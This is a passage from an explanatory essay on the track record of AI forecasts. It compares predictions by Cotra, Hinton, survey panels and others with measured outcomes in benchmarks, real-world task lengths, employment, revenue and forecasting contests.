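Cotra wrote at the time that she had spent less effort on algorithms than on any other part of the model. Her main source measured progress in image recognition, where the computation required to match AlexNet, a neural network from 2012, had halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 68% a year. She suspected that such a narrow test would overstate progress on general AI, so she chose a slower rate. Later research found that progress is much faster on hard tasks, where researchers still have many improvements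 to find, than on easy ones like matching AlexNet, so her adjustment went in the wrong direction.

Nobody has yet built the AI Cotra described, so whether her date is too late remains a matter of opinion. According to Astral Codex Ten, the 2050s are no longer plausible, and current opinion ranges from the late 2020s to the 2040s. Cotra herself moved her estimate to about 2040 in 2022. But in May 2026 the median expert on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. If they do, the median forecast for when is around 2050. Together, these answers imply a 50% chance by the late 2050s, slightly later than in Cotra's model. The panellists had to predict their own future agreement as well as the technology, and they answered before that year's mathematical results. They had also underestimated the speed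 of progress on benchmarks, which is a reason to give their date less weight.

### Radiologists, office work and the economy

Hinton's 2016 forecast about radiologists erred in the opposite direction. Even his outer limit of ten years has passed, and American hospitals employ more radiologists than before. Cotra had written her assumptions down, so critics could find the wrong one and replace it. Hinton went straight from how well software would read scans to how many people hospitals should train, and left out everything in between. Suppose, with invented figures, that software saves 30% of a radiologist's time per patient while the number of patients rises by 60%. The demand for radiologists is then:

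0.7 × 1.6 = 1.12

Hospitals would need 12% more of them, although the software worked.

Something similar may be happening with forecasts of office work. Many people predict AI's effects by extending the trend in METR's time horizon, which has doubled every few months. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the technology writer Ramez Naam compares those projections with records of the tasks that researchers at OpenAI and Google gave to AI in 2026. After he allowed for faulty instructions and tools, AI could handle tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI with an 80% success rate. Projections from benchmarks were roughly six hours for Google and nine hours for OpenAI, which are 41 and 33 times longer. The original *AI 2027*, a widely read 2025 forecast, overestimated the length of real tasks AI could handle by a factor of more than 100.

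Some of this gap was foreseeable. METR times a generally skilled programmer, but someone who already knows a project may work up to ten times faster. Benchmarks also favour tasks that a computer can mark automatically. Exponential growth could soon close what remains, since a factor of 33 is only about five doublings, or 20 months at one doubling every four months.

Naam answers that AI's performance on OpenAI's real tasks improved far more slowly between June and October than the projections implied, so the gap was widening. This is good evidence against treating a benchmark as a description of a job. It is weaker evidence about the long-run rate of improvement, because it covers a few months at one company. An 80% success rate is also a demanding standard. AI that succeeds at half of much longer tasks can save a lot of work if people can easily spot the failures.

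AI's effects on the wider economy have been modest so far. The writer Richard Hanania considers people who predicted that AI would get much better very fast clearly right. He distinguishes them from people who predicted that it would transform the world, and asks where the growth and the job losses are. Murphy and colleagues, citing research available in late 2025, describe the overall effects on employment as small, but note some evidence that firms were hiring fewer beginners in occupations exposed to AI. The share of beginners among new hires at 15 large technology companies fell from 15% in 2023 to about 7% by late 2025, though panellists disagreed about how much of the fall was due to AI.

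Economic growth is harder to interpret, because building AI adds to output before anyone uses it. The economist Jason Furman, whom Murphy and colleagues cite, attributed about half of American growth in early 2025 to the AI boom. Much of that was spending on equipment and software, which is weak evidence of whether AI had made other workers more productive.

The absence of a transformation by 2026 cannot refute forecasts with later dates. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that AI could raise unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years, a period that ends in 2030. Mayland compares AI to a battery that charges quickly as capabilities improve but discharges slowly as companies and regulators adapt. If he is right, we should expect a few years of weak effects even from a very powerful technology.

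### Did experts underpredict capability and overpredict consequences?

In the cases so far, Tao, the tournament's participants and most of the panel underestimated AI's abilities, while Hinton overestimated one of its effects. These cases suggest a pattern in which experts make both errors, but different people made the two kinds of forecast. Establishing the pattern would require forecasts of both abilities and effects from the same people.

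In a survey around the start of 2025, 421 people forecast AI's progress over that year, and Epoch AI compared their median answers with what happened.

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security puzzles) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
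| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who called technology the country's main problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

These forecasters were nearly right about two of the five benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. They overpredicted public concern by a factor of three. Revenue, which measures how much people pay to use AI, was the most concrete consequence in the survey, and they underpredicted it by almost half. The starting figure they saw for it was several months old, which explains some but not most of the error.

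The participants were not typical experts. The AI Digest, which ran the survey, recruited them mainly through posts on X and its monthly newsletter, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. They forecast benchmark results well, which suggests that some of the surprise among others came from not following the field closely. Yet participants who expected such machines before 2030 forecast no more accurately than those who expected them later.

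In 2025 the statistician Nate Silver predicted that AI would take 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen predicted one or two years, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future*. In September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest with hundreds of entrants, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found that a team of ten professionals was still slightly ahead of a team of the ten best AI systems, but chance could easily explain the margin. Cowen's prediction was much closer than Silver's. Some well-known people did foresee the speed of AI's progress, so anyone who claims that "experts" missed it should specify which experts.

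There is fairly strong evidence that people underpredicted AI's capability in the 2022 tournament, the panel's coding forecast and the Riemann hypothesis, although these cases are related. The evidence is weaker for practical work, where projections from benchmarks were too high. The evidence that people overpredicted AI's consequences comes mainly from forecasts by Hinton and by a few company leaders whose deadlines have mostly not passed.

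The panel's experts were much more cautious than those leaders. According to *Introducing LEAP*, the median expert expects white-collar employment in the United States to grow by 2% by 2030, compared with 6.8% if past trends continue. The experts who underpredicted AI's coding scores will have overpredicted its effect on jobs if this employment grows by 6% or more, and underpredicted that effect too if it shrinks.
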